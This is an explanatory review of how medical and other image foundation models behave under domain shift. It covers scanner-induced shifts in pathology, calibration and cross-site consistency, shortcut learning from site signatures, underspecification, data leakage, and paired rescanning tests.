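# Reliability of foundation models under domain shift and consistency of their outputs across deployment sites

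## Foundation models, deployment sites and domain shift

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on a large and varied body of data and then reuse for many tasks. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of 705 studies, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) count a model as a foundation model only if its first round of training was broad enough to support reuse, so size alone is not enough. Language models are the familiar example, but hospitals and research groups also use foundation models that process tissue slides, brain scans, blood smears or patient records.

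A deployment site is the place where a model runs, together with its equipment. It can be a hospital with its own scanners, laboratory routines and patients, or a server with a particular processor and software version. Data at a site rarely match the model's training data exactly, and this difference is called domain shift (or distribution shift). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as the capacity to work accurately, consistently and robustly, particularly under such shifts. A model can meet one of these demands and fail another, so it helps to distinguish them.

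### From a slide to a prediction

Digital pathology, the study of tissue on scanned slides, shows the problem most clearly because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on several scanners and compare the results.

Foundation models are first pretrained, usually without diagnoses. UNI, a widely used pathology model, was trained on more than 100 million small image squares from over 100,000 slides (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026, *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*). Most recent models of this kind learn through DINOv2, a method that trains a network to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image and to fill in hidden patches. Pretraining produces an encoder, a function that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images get nearby embeddings. *Towards robust foundation models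 for digital pathology* (2026) reports that models also learn non-biological features of the laboratory and the scanner, so this similarity reflects where and how an image was made as well as the tissue it shows.

Producing a diagnosis from an embedding requires a head, a small model trained to turn embeddings into a prediction for one task. Pathology groups typically keep the encoder frozen, so its weights stay fixed while the head learns. This approach needs few labelled cases and lets one encoder serve many heads, but any quirk of the encoder is passed on to all of them. Other approaches update some or all of the encoder's weights, though Phuntsho and colleagues found in controlled comparisons that none of the options was consistently best.

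The pipeline that Thiringer and colleagues built is typical. A scanner digitises a stained section of breast tumour. Software discards the empty glass and cuts the rest into square tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, each about a tenth of a millimetre across. The frozen encoder $f$ turns each tile $t_k$ into an embedding of between 512 and 2,560 numbers, depending on the encoder (they compared 14). An aggregator then has to combine all the tiles of a slide. Theirs learns an attention weight $a_k$ for each tile, so that informative regions count for more, and a last linear layer produces the probability $\hat p$. In simplified form:

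$$h = \sum_k a_k f(t_k), \qquad \hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The attention weights sum to one, $w$ and $b$ are learned parameters, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The aggregator and the linear layer form the head.

They trained their heads on a public collection of breast tumours and tested them on 384 slides from one Stockholm hospital. They had scanned each slide on five devices, which gave 1,920 images. Differences in output between the five images of one slide cannot come from the patient or the staining.

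### What changes between sites

Let $x$ stand for the input and $y$ for the correct label. The training data follow some joint distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x, y)$, and the cases at a site follow $p_{\text{site}}(x, y)$. Domain shift means that

$$p_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{site}}(x, y).$$

The inequality is too general to act on. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, remark that if the two distributions can differ without limit, learning from the training set is arguably pointless. They therefore ask which factor of the distribution has changed. To do this, they add a variable $z$ for the patient's true anatomy, which the image $x$ records imperfectly.

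Acquisition shift is a change in $p(x \mid z)$, where the same tissue is recorded differently. For example, a hospital may replace its slide scanner, making every image slightly bluer. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a brain-tumour model is trained on images from a 3-tesla research scanner and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. The change also affects $p(x, y)$, even though $z$ does not appear in it. For a label that does not depend on the image, such as the result of a separate laboratory test, $p(x, y) = \sum_z p(x \mid z)\,p(z, y)$, so a new scanner changes $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of images within each class.

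Label shift is a change in the class proportions, $p(y)$, while the images within each class look the same. For example, cancer is more common among patients referred to a cancer centre because doctors suspect the disease than among people at a screening clinic, most of whom are healthy. Suppose a head trained on slides of which half showed cancer gives a new slide a cancer probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. At a clinic where one slide in ten shows cancer, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by one ninth, so the correct probability for the same image is 0.31. Anyone who knows the local class proportions can make this correction.

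Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, so the same input should receive a different label. If two hospitals follow different grading policies, pathologists may call a tumour grade 2 at one and grade 3 at the other. Definitions also change over time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of sepsis, where the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction. A model trained on records from before the change still predicts sepsis by the old definition. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most difficult form of shift, and Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the labels changed. Staff may have to relabel part of the data.

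Terminology varies between papers. Castro and colleagues write "prevalence shift" for label shift and "annotation shift" for concept shift. They also describe differences in patients' age, sex or ancestry and in the physical form a disease takes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies scanner differences as covariate shift, a term that normally implies that $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. That assumption is risky for scanners because a given shade of purple may indicate dense nuclei on one device and ordinary tissue on another, in which case $p(y \mid x)$ changes as well as $p(x)$.

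Whether outputs should be identical across sites depends on the kind of shift. Under pure acquisition shift they more or less should be, because the patient's condition has not changed, though a slightly less certain probability is legitimate if the scanner loses detail and so removes evidence. Under label shift, a well-calibrated model should give the same image different probabilities at the cancer centre and the screening clinic, and under concept shift even the correct label differs. Real sites usually mix these kinds of shift. The patients in the 3-tesla example were also older than those in the clinics, so a drop in performance there would have at least two possible causes.

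### Accuracy, calibration and consistency

An invented example with ten slides is enough to define the usual measures. A head predicts whether each tumour has oestrogen receptors, which affects the choice of treatment. Five of the ten tumours have them. The laboratory scans every slide on two scanners.

| Slide | True status | Score, scanner A | Score, scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.95 | 0.75 |
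| 2 | positive | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | positive | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | positive | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 5 | negative | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 6 | positive | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 7 | negative | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 8 | negative | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 9 | negative | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10 | negative | 0.05 | 0.02 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The positive slide scores higher in 24 of the 25 pairs of one positive and one negative slide, all except slide 6 against slide 5, so the AUC is 24/25, or 0.96. Scanner B gives lower scores but keeps their order, so its AUC is also 0.96.

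To act on a score, a clinic needs a decision threshold, say 0.5, above which it treats the case as positive. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of negative cases that score below it. Both are 80% on scanner A, but on scanner B sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 100%.

Calibration concerns the scores as probabilities: of all cases with a score near 0.7, about 70% should be positive. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ cases into bins by score and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of cases $n_b$ in it:

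$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{mean score in } b - \text{share of positives in } b\,\bigr|$$

With one bin on each side of 0.5, scanner A has a mean score of 0.75 where 80% are positive and 0.25 where 20% are, an ECE of 0.05. Scanner B has three slides in the upper bin, with a mean score of 0.65, and all three are positive. Its ECE comes to 0.17. (Ten slides are far too few for a real estimate. For tasks with several classes the usual version compares the model's confidence in its chosen class with how often that choice is right.)

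Cross-site consistency is different from accuracy. The head classifies eight of ten slides correctly on each scanner, but its results for slides 4 and 5 change with the scanner. Slide 6 is consistently misclassified because its score falls below the threshold on both scanners. In the extreme case, a head that labels every tumour positive gives consistent results at every hospital but misclassifies every negative case.

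In published results, these properties do not always change together. Authors most readily report accuracy by site. In *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026), a UNI-based classifier that identifies how a laboratory preserved a tissue sample reached 89% accuracy on test slides from its home institution, 56% on slides from Augsburg and 50% on slides from Regensburg. The paper attributes the drop to the outside hospitals' scanners, which came from other manufacturers. That is plausible, but the slides also came from other laboratories and patients, so the comparison cannot isolate the scanner's effect. The classifier's AUC was 0.72 at both outside hospitals, although its accuracy differed by six percentage points.

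Domain shift can harm calibration more than the drop in accuracy alone would suggest. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained simple heads on 15 frozen encoders to sort white blood cells into five types. On the home data set the heads were close to perfect, with an ECE of 0.004. On three other data sets, macro-F1, which averages performance over the classes, dropped by 34% to 72%, and the ECE rose to an average of 0.35. The heads made many more mistakes but still assigned them high confidence. The model that ranks cases best also may not be the best calibrated. In *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status* (2026), a study of a gene mutation in brain tumours, BiomedCLIP had a higher AUC than TabPFN at an outside hospital but was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.07.

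Only repeated recordings of the same case test consistency directly. Thiringer and colleagues found roughly the same pattern as in the ten slides. AUC stayed largely similar across the five scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so the appropriate threshold depended on the scanner. (In the table, a threshold of 0.3 on scanner B would restore all of scanner A's decisions.) *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) found better consistency across three scanners on the same prostate slides. Most slides received the same cancer grade on each scanner, and most of the others moved by one grade, which is a milder error unless a treatment rule separates those two grades.

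Such tests are still uncommon. The dataset paper *SCORPION* (2025) observes that earlier work mostly measured performance on unseen scanners and did not compare outputs for the same tissue. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 biomedical models and found no robustness test for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, for a third of the models, was similar performance on several data sets, but the ten slides show how little can be inferred from that about any one patient. Calibration is reported even less often. Of the 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 173 had independent external validation and 10 reported anything on calibration or uncertainty.

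### Who needs the same answer everywhere

A laboratory that has one scanner and chose its threshold on its own cases can concentrate on accuracy and calibration rather than consistency across sites, at least until it replaces the scanner.

When a patient changes hospital, the new hospital may scan the old slide again. If the score then drops from 0.65 to 0.45, the result turns from positive to negative although the tissue is the same. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) warns that scanner differences can move patients across diagnostic or triage thresholds with no biological reason. The scanner's effect is harder to spot when the new hospital takes a fresh sample, because a doctor may read the difference between the two scores as a change in the disease. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses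 the term "scanner bias" for outputs that vary with the device, and describes it as an obstacle to clinicians' trust.

Clinical trials pool patients from many hospitals. If a trial admits everyone with a score above 0.5, a hospital with scanner A enrols four of the five receptor-positive patients and mistakenly enrols one receptor-negative patient, while a hospital with scanner B enrols three of the positive patients and no negative ones. The two groups differ before treatment, and an investigator who later compares the hospitals will find a difference caused by the scanners.

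A company that sells one product with one threshold has the same problem at a larger scale. It measures a sensitivity of 80% on scanner A and prints that figure in the documentation, and a customer with scanner B gets 60%. The company could set a separate threshold for each scanner, but it would need suitable slides from every new installation to do so.

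## Why broadly trained models still fail at new sites

An encoder pretrained on 100,000 slides has processed far more variety than any single laboratory produces, yet it can still fail at a new hospital. Five mechanisms can cause these failures, and they arise at different stages, from pretraining to labelling at the new site. A remedy for one may therefore do nothing for another. For example, adding slides from more hospitals cannot show which grading rule a pathologist at the new site follows.

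### Pretraining keeps whatever tells images apart

DINOv2 and related self-supervised methods train models to match views, mostly crops of the same image, while keeping the outputs for different images varied. All crops of an image share its stain, scanner colours, sharpness and compression. Encoding these properties makes the crops easier to match, and nothing in the training objective marks them as irrelevant. Developers usually change the colours of the crops at random, which weakens this cue but doesn't remove it.

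The incentive to recognise the scanner is easiest to quantify for contrastive methods, which train the network to pick the matching image out of a batch. Suppose a batch holds 1,000 tiles, 100 from each of ten scanners. Recognising the scanner narrows the search from 1,000 candidates to 100, which supplies 3.3 of the 10 bits needed to find the match. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* removes this advantage by drawing all candidates from a single combination of scanner and stain, so the network has to use the tissue to find the match.

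Ordinary pretraining leaves a site signature in the embedding, which is information about where or on what device a laboratory recorded the image. Sharma and Tapadiva trained a simple classifier to tell from an embedding which of four data sets a blood-cell image came from. They gave every data set the same mix of cell types so that the classifier could not use differences in the mix. Its accuracy was 99% to 100% across 11 encoders, compared with 25% for guessing. A classifier for cell type, using the same encoders, reached 78% to 97%. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports a similar pattern in tissue slides, where embeddings cluster by medical centre more strongly than by tissue or cancer type.

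A signature does no harm until a head responds to it. As a simplification, suppose a new scanner adds the same vector $\delta$ to every embedding $h$. The score of a linear head, before its conversion to a probability, becomes

$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot \delta.$$

Every case's score shifts by the same amount, $w \cdot \delta$. With two classes, this leaves the AUC unchanged but the threshold no longer fits, as with the ten slides. With more classes, each class has its own weight vector and therefore its own offset, so predictions shift towards the class with the largest offset. Training data from a single scanner contain no example of $\delta$, so nothing in them pushes $w \cdot \delta$ towards zero. Data from several sites contain such differences, but the head can also learn to rely on those differences.

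### The head can learn the hospital instead of the disease

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not at other sites. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 slides to a training set, and 90% of A's slides are malignant but only 10% of B's. A head that uses only the site signature can label every slide from A malignant and every slide from B benign. Hospital C, which contributed no training data, has equal numbers of malignant and benign slides.

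| Test data | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B pooled | 90% | 0.90 |
| A alone | 90% | 0.50 |
| B alone | 90% | 0.50 |
| C | 50% | 0.50 |

At C the signature carries no information about the diagnosis, so the head is right half the time whether it scores C's slides like A's, like B's or like a mixture of the two. Breaking accuracy down by hospital would not have revealed the problem, because it is 90% at both A and B. The AUC within each hospital does reveal it, because all slides from one hospital get the same score and the head cannot rank them.

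A real head also uses the tissue, but it may still fail at C. Suppose the tissue looks malignant in 80% of malignant slides and benign in 80% of benign ones. Malignant-looking tissue then multiplies the odds of cancer by 4 and benign-looking tissue divides them by 4, while coming from A multiplies the odds by 9 and coming from B divides them by 9. A benign-looking slide from A therefore has odds of 9 to 4, a cancer probability of 69%, and the best possible head for the pooled data classifies it as malignant. In fact, this head classifies every slide according to its hospital. It scores 90% on pooled test data, compared with 80% for a head that ignores the hospital, so ordinary training and model selection favour the head that fails at C. Its calculation is sound at A, where local prevalence is real evidence, but it wrongly applies A's prevalence to a hospital whose slides merely look like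 A's.

In 2026, BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose members helped build the PathoROB robustness benchmark, described a real case. A model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with specimens from more than 140 institutions, has an extreme correlation between source site and cancer type. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that each source-site code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so the code determines the cancer type. A hospital that sent two types of cancer has two codes, so knowing the hospital alone is less informative. If a developer splits the archive at random, the same codes appear in the training and test sets, and a head that recognises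 them from the image scores highly. Testing on institutions kept out of training removes that advantage.

### Equal test scores can hide different models

In the two-hospital example, the data favor the wrong answer, so a second training run would produce the same defect. Sometimes the data fit several answers equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave differently outside that distribution, and an arbitrary detail such as the random seed determines which one the developer gets.

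A simple epidemic model shows how models that fit the same data can make different predictions. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows exponentially at a rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately, so two pairs of values can fit the observed weeks equally well and predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

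D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random initialisation. They then tested the ten versions on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera type, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a test that accounted for the difference in size still gave a one-sided p-value of 0.007. Two versions with almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the fifth.

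Large-scale pretraining did not remove the effect. The same group fine-tuned 30 copies of one checkpoint of Big Transfer, an image model pretrained on about 300 million pictures. All reached about 86% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. On ImageNet classes that also occur in ObjectNet, a set of pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies disagreed on 9% of images. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 25%. Part of that increase comes from accuracy falling to 52%, because models that make more errors can disagree more often.

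A logistic head with the usual penalty on large weights is a partial exception. With a fixed encoder and fixed data, it has a single best solution, so retraining produces the same head. The choice of encoder, head type and penalty strength is still arbitrary. A hospital's validation result applies only to the trained model it tested, not to the training procedure. If a vendor retrains the network, even on the same data with the same code, the new model needs to be tested at every site.

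### Pretraining may not cover the new site

Early evidence suggested that broad enough data would solve much of the problem. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image model pretrained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, which lost far less accuracy than its predecessors on sketches and other unusual images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues compared five possible causes of this gain, including training set size and the use of language, and concluded that the diversity of the training images accounted for most of it.

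Later results suggest that diverse training data helps but is not enough. When BIFOLD and its partners tested 20 pathology models, larger models with more diverse training data were among the best, yet every model had robustness deficits. Many large pathology collections lack diversity because their slides come from one institution or a few health systems. A hundred thousand slides from one laboratory may include thousands of tumours but have been scanned on only a few machines.

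Results from satellite images also suggest that a large pretraining set doesn't ensure good performance at new sites. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) used four image encoders to predict how many people commute between places, and scored each by the overlap between predicted and real flows, where 1 is perfect. RemoteCLIP, which learned from captioned satellite images, did best on US counties, the training domain, with 0.602. On UK districts, without further training, AlphaEarth, an encoder with geographical and physical grounding, did best with 0.515, a third higher than RemoteCLIP's score there. DINOv3, despite its very large pretraining set, scored close to zero on 14 cities around the world.

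Pretraining on the right kind of image does not guarantee stability either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 frozen encoders on satellite and aerial images. Across four classification data sets, encoders pretrained on such images were no more accurate or better calibrated on clean data than encoders pretrained on ImageNet, and no more stable under simulated cloud and other disturbances. They were also more overconfident. On the two data sets where all encoders received the same colour images, their expected calibration error under cloud rose from 0.023 to 0.44, compared with 0.024 to 0.25 for the ImageNet encoders. The simulations degrade images of familiar places, so they test how well encoders handle new viewing conditions but not new regions.

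The blood-cell encoders offer a more direct test of whether exposure to a site's images helps. DinoBloom, a family of blood-cell models, was pretrained on all three of the outside data sets, but the head used with its largest model was trained only on the home data set, and that model came tenth of 15 on one of the outside sets. In a separate experiment, Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned a general encoder with labels from one outside source and then trained a fresh head on the home data. Macro-F1 rose by 0.28 on that source and by 0.15 on another that was not used to train the encoder. Exposure can therefore help, especially at the site it covers, but the fine-tuning adapted the encoder to the task and the scanner at the same time, so this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

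### Labels follow local conventions

A model can interpret an image correctly and still give the wrong answer at a new site because the site uses different categories. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) tested DeepFaune, a species classifier from a French-led consortium, on 20,212 British images from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. DeepFaune's accuracy was 56.5% against British species labels but 91.4% when scored at its own coarser level. It labels every squirrel "squirrel", whereas British conservation work has to separate the protected red squirrel from the invasive grey one. It also has no class for the curlew. A version that Fergus had fine-tuned on British classes reached 88.8% by either standard. DeepFaune's low score came from its limited set of labels, so it is a poor measure of how well the model handles British images.

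Unwritten labelling habits are harder to spot than a missing class. In *SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026), for example, two experts independently labelled 1,000 animal images from Japanese camera traps and agreed on 77.7% of them. When both named a species, they agreed on 94.8%, and 190 of the 223 disagreements involved the labels "unknown" or "no animal". In 50 cases, one expert wrote "unknown" where the other wrote "sika deer".

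A model that copied the first expert perfectly would score 77.7% against the second expert's labels. If each expert had labelled a different site, this gap would look like domain shift, and any encoder change that removed it at one site would create one at the other. Hospitals with different rules for borderline tumours have the same problem, and need either a common rule or a separate decision step for each site.

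### Fifteen encoders and four sources of blood cells

Sharma and Tapadiva examined several of these mechanisms in one benchmark. Their home data set, Acevedo, has 10,298 images of white blood cells from a CellaVision microscope system. The outside sets are Matek; MLL23, from a Metafer scanner; and Raabin, taken with a smartphone on an Olympus microscope. For each encoder, they trained a logistic head on 70% of the home images, then tested it on the remaining 30% and, without adjustment, on the outside sets.

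Six of the 15 encoders show the range of results. RedDino and DinoBloom specialise in blood cells, Lunit-DINO and Phikon specialise in tissue, and DINOv2 is a general image model. The entries are macro-F1 scores.

| Encoder | Home | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-S (small) | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
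| Lunit-DINO | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| DinoBloom-L (large) | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| Phikon | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |

All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on the home data set. On other data sets, individual scores were 29% to 75% lower, a slightly wider range than the paper's summary gives. The ranking also changed. DinoBloom-L led on the home data set and on Matek but came tenth on MLL23, 0.15 behind RedDino. Lunit-DINO and Phikon tied on the home data set but differed by 0.20 on MLL23. The rank correlation between home and MLL23 scores was 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When each data set served in turn as the home set, the best encoder on the home set lost its lead in 8 of 12 transfers.

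Some of this instability comes from the home test being too easy. Differences of less than two percentage points are too small to rank 15 encoders reliably, regardless of how they perform at other sites. Whatever the cause, someone choosing a model could not have used the home test to identify the encoder that did best on MLL23.

The errors were systematic. On MLL23, the mid-sized DinoBloom model recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and called 57% of them neutrophils, the most common white cell in healthy blood. DINOv2-B recognised 82% of lymphocytes on the same images. Sharma and Tapadiva also tried to reduce the heads' overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one fitted number to make a model more or less confident. Fitting that number on home data lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on outside data only from 0.35 to 0.32, because the heads were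 already well calibrated on home data and needed almost no correction there.

The standard way to remove a scanner's offset from the embeddings is to subtract the average embedding of a batch of new images and divide by the spread. But the average also depends on the mix of cells, so in a batch dominated by neutrophils, subtracting it removes part of what distinguishes a neutrophil. In tests with realistic, neutrophil-rich mixes, this method lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.08.

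Their alternative, Class-Balanced Re-standardization (CBR), uses the head's own provisional predictions to sort the batch into classes. It computes the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each predicted class and gives all classes in the set $C$ equal weight:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mu_c$$

It then subtracts $\bar\mu$ and divides by the spread within classes, which requires no labels or retraining. In tests on the three outside sets with six different cell mixes each, macro-F1 averaged over encoders rose in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 on average. For individual encoders, it fell in 29 of 270 cases, by up to 0.09, and the DinoBloom models accounted for 15 of those.

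The gain is small compared with losses of 0.29 to 0.74. Wrong provisional predictions explain part of the shortfall, but the average gain was still only 0.098 when the true classes replaced them. A common offset is therefore part of the problem, but probably a minor part. Most of the damage must come from changes that affect cells differently. CBR did little for calibration. It lowered the ECE from 0.35 to 0.29, and adding the home-fitted temperature lowered it to 0.25, which is still about 60 times the home value.

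These losses cannot be attributed to the scanner alone, because the four datasets also differ in patients, staining, preparation and annotators. DinoBloom was robust to simulated stain changes but still failed on MLL23.

### Do the same mechanisms appear outside medicine?

A fixed camera trap photographs the same background again and again, so if one species visits often, a model can learn to identify that species by the background, which doesn't work at a new site. Fergus cites an older experiment by Schneider and colleagues on images from Canadian parks, in which the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. The experiment used convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, which is less varied than the pretraining data of current foundation models.

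Inoshita and colleagues ran a comparable test on newer encoders, using 12,642 images, mostly infrared shots taken at night. They trained heads for five common species on two of three Japanese regions and tested them on the third.

| Frozen encoder | Mie | Shizuoka | Wakayama |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP (pretrained on species images) | 83.9% | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| DINOv2 (general) | 97.5% | 95.5% | 80.3% |

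Wakayama was also the hardest region for two fully fine-tuned networks. Across all four models, accuracy there was 16 to 27 percentage points below the average of the other two regions. As with the blood cells, specialised pretraining did not prevent the drop, and the general encoder did better in every region.

Chance differences between training runs cannot explain the gap. When the group fine-tuned a network with three random seeds, its accuracy in Wakayama was about 72% and varied by less than one point, compared with 87% and 96% in the other regions. By the reasoning of D'Amour and colleagues, a weakness shared by models that differ only in their seed suggests that underspecification is not the cause.

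It is less certain that the gap measures domain shift, because all three figures come from held-out regions and none shows how well a model does in Wakayama after training there. In the closest available test, BioCLIP heads were trained on some Wakayama cameras and tested on another. Their accuracy ranged from 47% to 76%, which is not clearly better than the 59% from heads trained in other regions. Either the Wakayama images are hard for any model, or each camera position is effectively a separate site.

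Calibration worsened much less than in the blood-cell study. BioCLIP's ECE was 0.078 in Wakayama and 0.054 in Mie. The head still labelled some hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs as sika deer with 97% to 99% confidence. Sika deer are among the most common animals in the data, and neutrophils are similarly common among white blood cells.

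## Measuring whether a case gets the same answer at every site

The blood-cell and camera-trap studies could not separate the effect of the equipment from that of the cases, because nobody had recorded the same cell or animal twice. A laboratory can easily do this with glass slides by rescanning them. It doesn't need a diagnosis for the slide, because it is only checking whether the output changes.

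### Rescans, new hospitals and simulations

Paired data are recordings of the same case under two or more conditions. Rescanned slides are the cleanest kind because only the scanner and its software differ. Other tests either vary more than the scanner and software or simulate that difference.

| Test | What differs | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Same slide on two scanners | Scanner and its software | Effects of new patients, staining or labelling rules |
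| Neighbouring tissue sections stained by two laboratories | Staining and, slightly, the tissue | Effects of new patients or labelling rules |
| Held-out hospital | Everything at once | The cause of a drop, or whether one patient's result would change |
| Simulated change to an image | Whatever the programmer altered | Effects that nobody thought to simulate |

Pairing matters because tissue can vary far more than scanners do. *SCORPION* shows this with 480 tissue regions, each scanned on five devices. In a plot of the colours of all the images, the scanners overlap so much that they look alike. When each region's values on a reference scanner are subtracted, most of the scanners separate clearly.

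Testing on a held-out hospital comes closer to real use, because patients, staining, scanner and labelling all change together, as they do when a hospital installs a model. For the same reason, the test cannot show which change caused a drop in accuracy, such as the fixation classifier's drop in Augsburg and Regensburg. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* reports another result that suggests the scanners were the cause in that case. The classifier was 81% accurate on TCGA slides, which also came from other laboratories and patients but were scanned on a Leica, the same make as the home hospital's scanner. Rescanning the Augsburg slides on a Leica would test this explanation directly.

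The two designs work well together. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* tested models trained on Swedish and Norwegian biopsies on 339 slides from a hospital in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, with every slide scanned on three devices. Using slides from a new hospital tests all the differences between sites together, and the models detected 97% to 99% of the cancers that a local pathologist had diagnosed. Comparing the three scans of each slide isolates the effect of the scanner.

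Simulated changes, such as a computed colour shift, take almost no effort to make, and a developer can increase them step by step. They may still leave out the changes that matter, as they did with DinoBloom.

All these tests are rare. Of the 50 or so biomedical models that Xian and colleagues examined, 9.8% had results from external sites, 5.9% from shifted data and 3.9% from synthetic data.

### Test slides that the encoder has already processed

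A held-out hospital is a fair test only if its slides were not used to build the model. This is easy to check for a head but often impossible for an encoder, because developers typically do not publish their pretraining data. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023), which introduced UNI, warns that results may be too optimistic if the encoder processed the test images during pretraining, even without labels. For tasks where it trained heads on TCGA, the UNI group therefore took its main results from other collections.

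In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), an open version of CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet test photographs with near-duplicates in its pretraining data than on those without. Exposure to near-duplicates may not explain the whole gap, because images that people copy often may also be easier to recognise.

Deleting the duplicates isn't always enough, because the model may still have trained on the same type of image. CLIP did well on drawings and other renditions even after earlier work corrected for near-copies of test images in its training data. But when researchers trained CLIP on natural photographs alone in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), it did much worse on renditions. Similarly, a pathology test set can consist entirely of new patients but come from a laboratory whose images were in the training data.

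Some test sets share patients or hospitals with the training data. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced the patients and hospitals in the data used for models that answer written questions about slides. One widely used training collection, WSI-Bench, contained 83% to 100% of the patients in four test sets drawn from TCGA. Another, WSI-VQA, kept its training and test patients separate, but every hospital in its test set had also supplied training slides. The audit covers only the stage at which a language model learns from question-and-answer pairs, so any overlap from the encoder's pretraining would be additional. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) reports that one published model, WSI-LLaVA, was more accurate on questions about patients in its training data than on questions without such overlap.

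In a paired test, pretraining on the test images does the most harm when it is uneven. If an encoder was pretrained on a slide's image from scanner A but not on the image from scanner B, its outputs may differ for that reason alone, and the tester will wrongly attribute the difference to the scanner. A private test collection lowers this risk, but other groups cannot repeat the test.

### Count patients, not images

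The 1,920 Stockholm images come from 384 patients. A tumour that is hard to diagnose on one scanner is usually hard to diagnose on all of them, so five images of the same tumour provide much less information than one image each of five tumours.

In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose one soft-tissue tumour of each of 14 types, cut 30 thin neighbouring sections from each tumour, and sent one section of each to each of 30 hospitals for staining. They then scanned the stained slides on three devices, producing 1,243 images of only 14 tumours. A model that misdiagnoses one tumour in every image of it loses seven percentage points of accuracy because of a single patient.

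A standard formula estimates how many independent cases such a collection is worth. With $n$ images, $m$ images per tumour and a correlation $\rho$ between the results for two images of the same tumour,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is about 89. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,243 images carry about as much information as 28 independent tumours. The simplest remedy is to calculate each statistic per specimen and average over specimens. For a confidence interval, the analyst should resample patients and keep each patient's images together.

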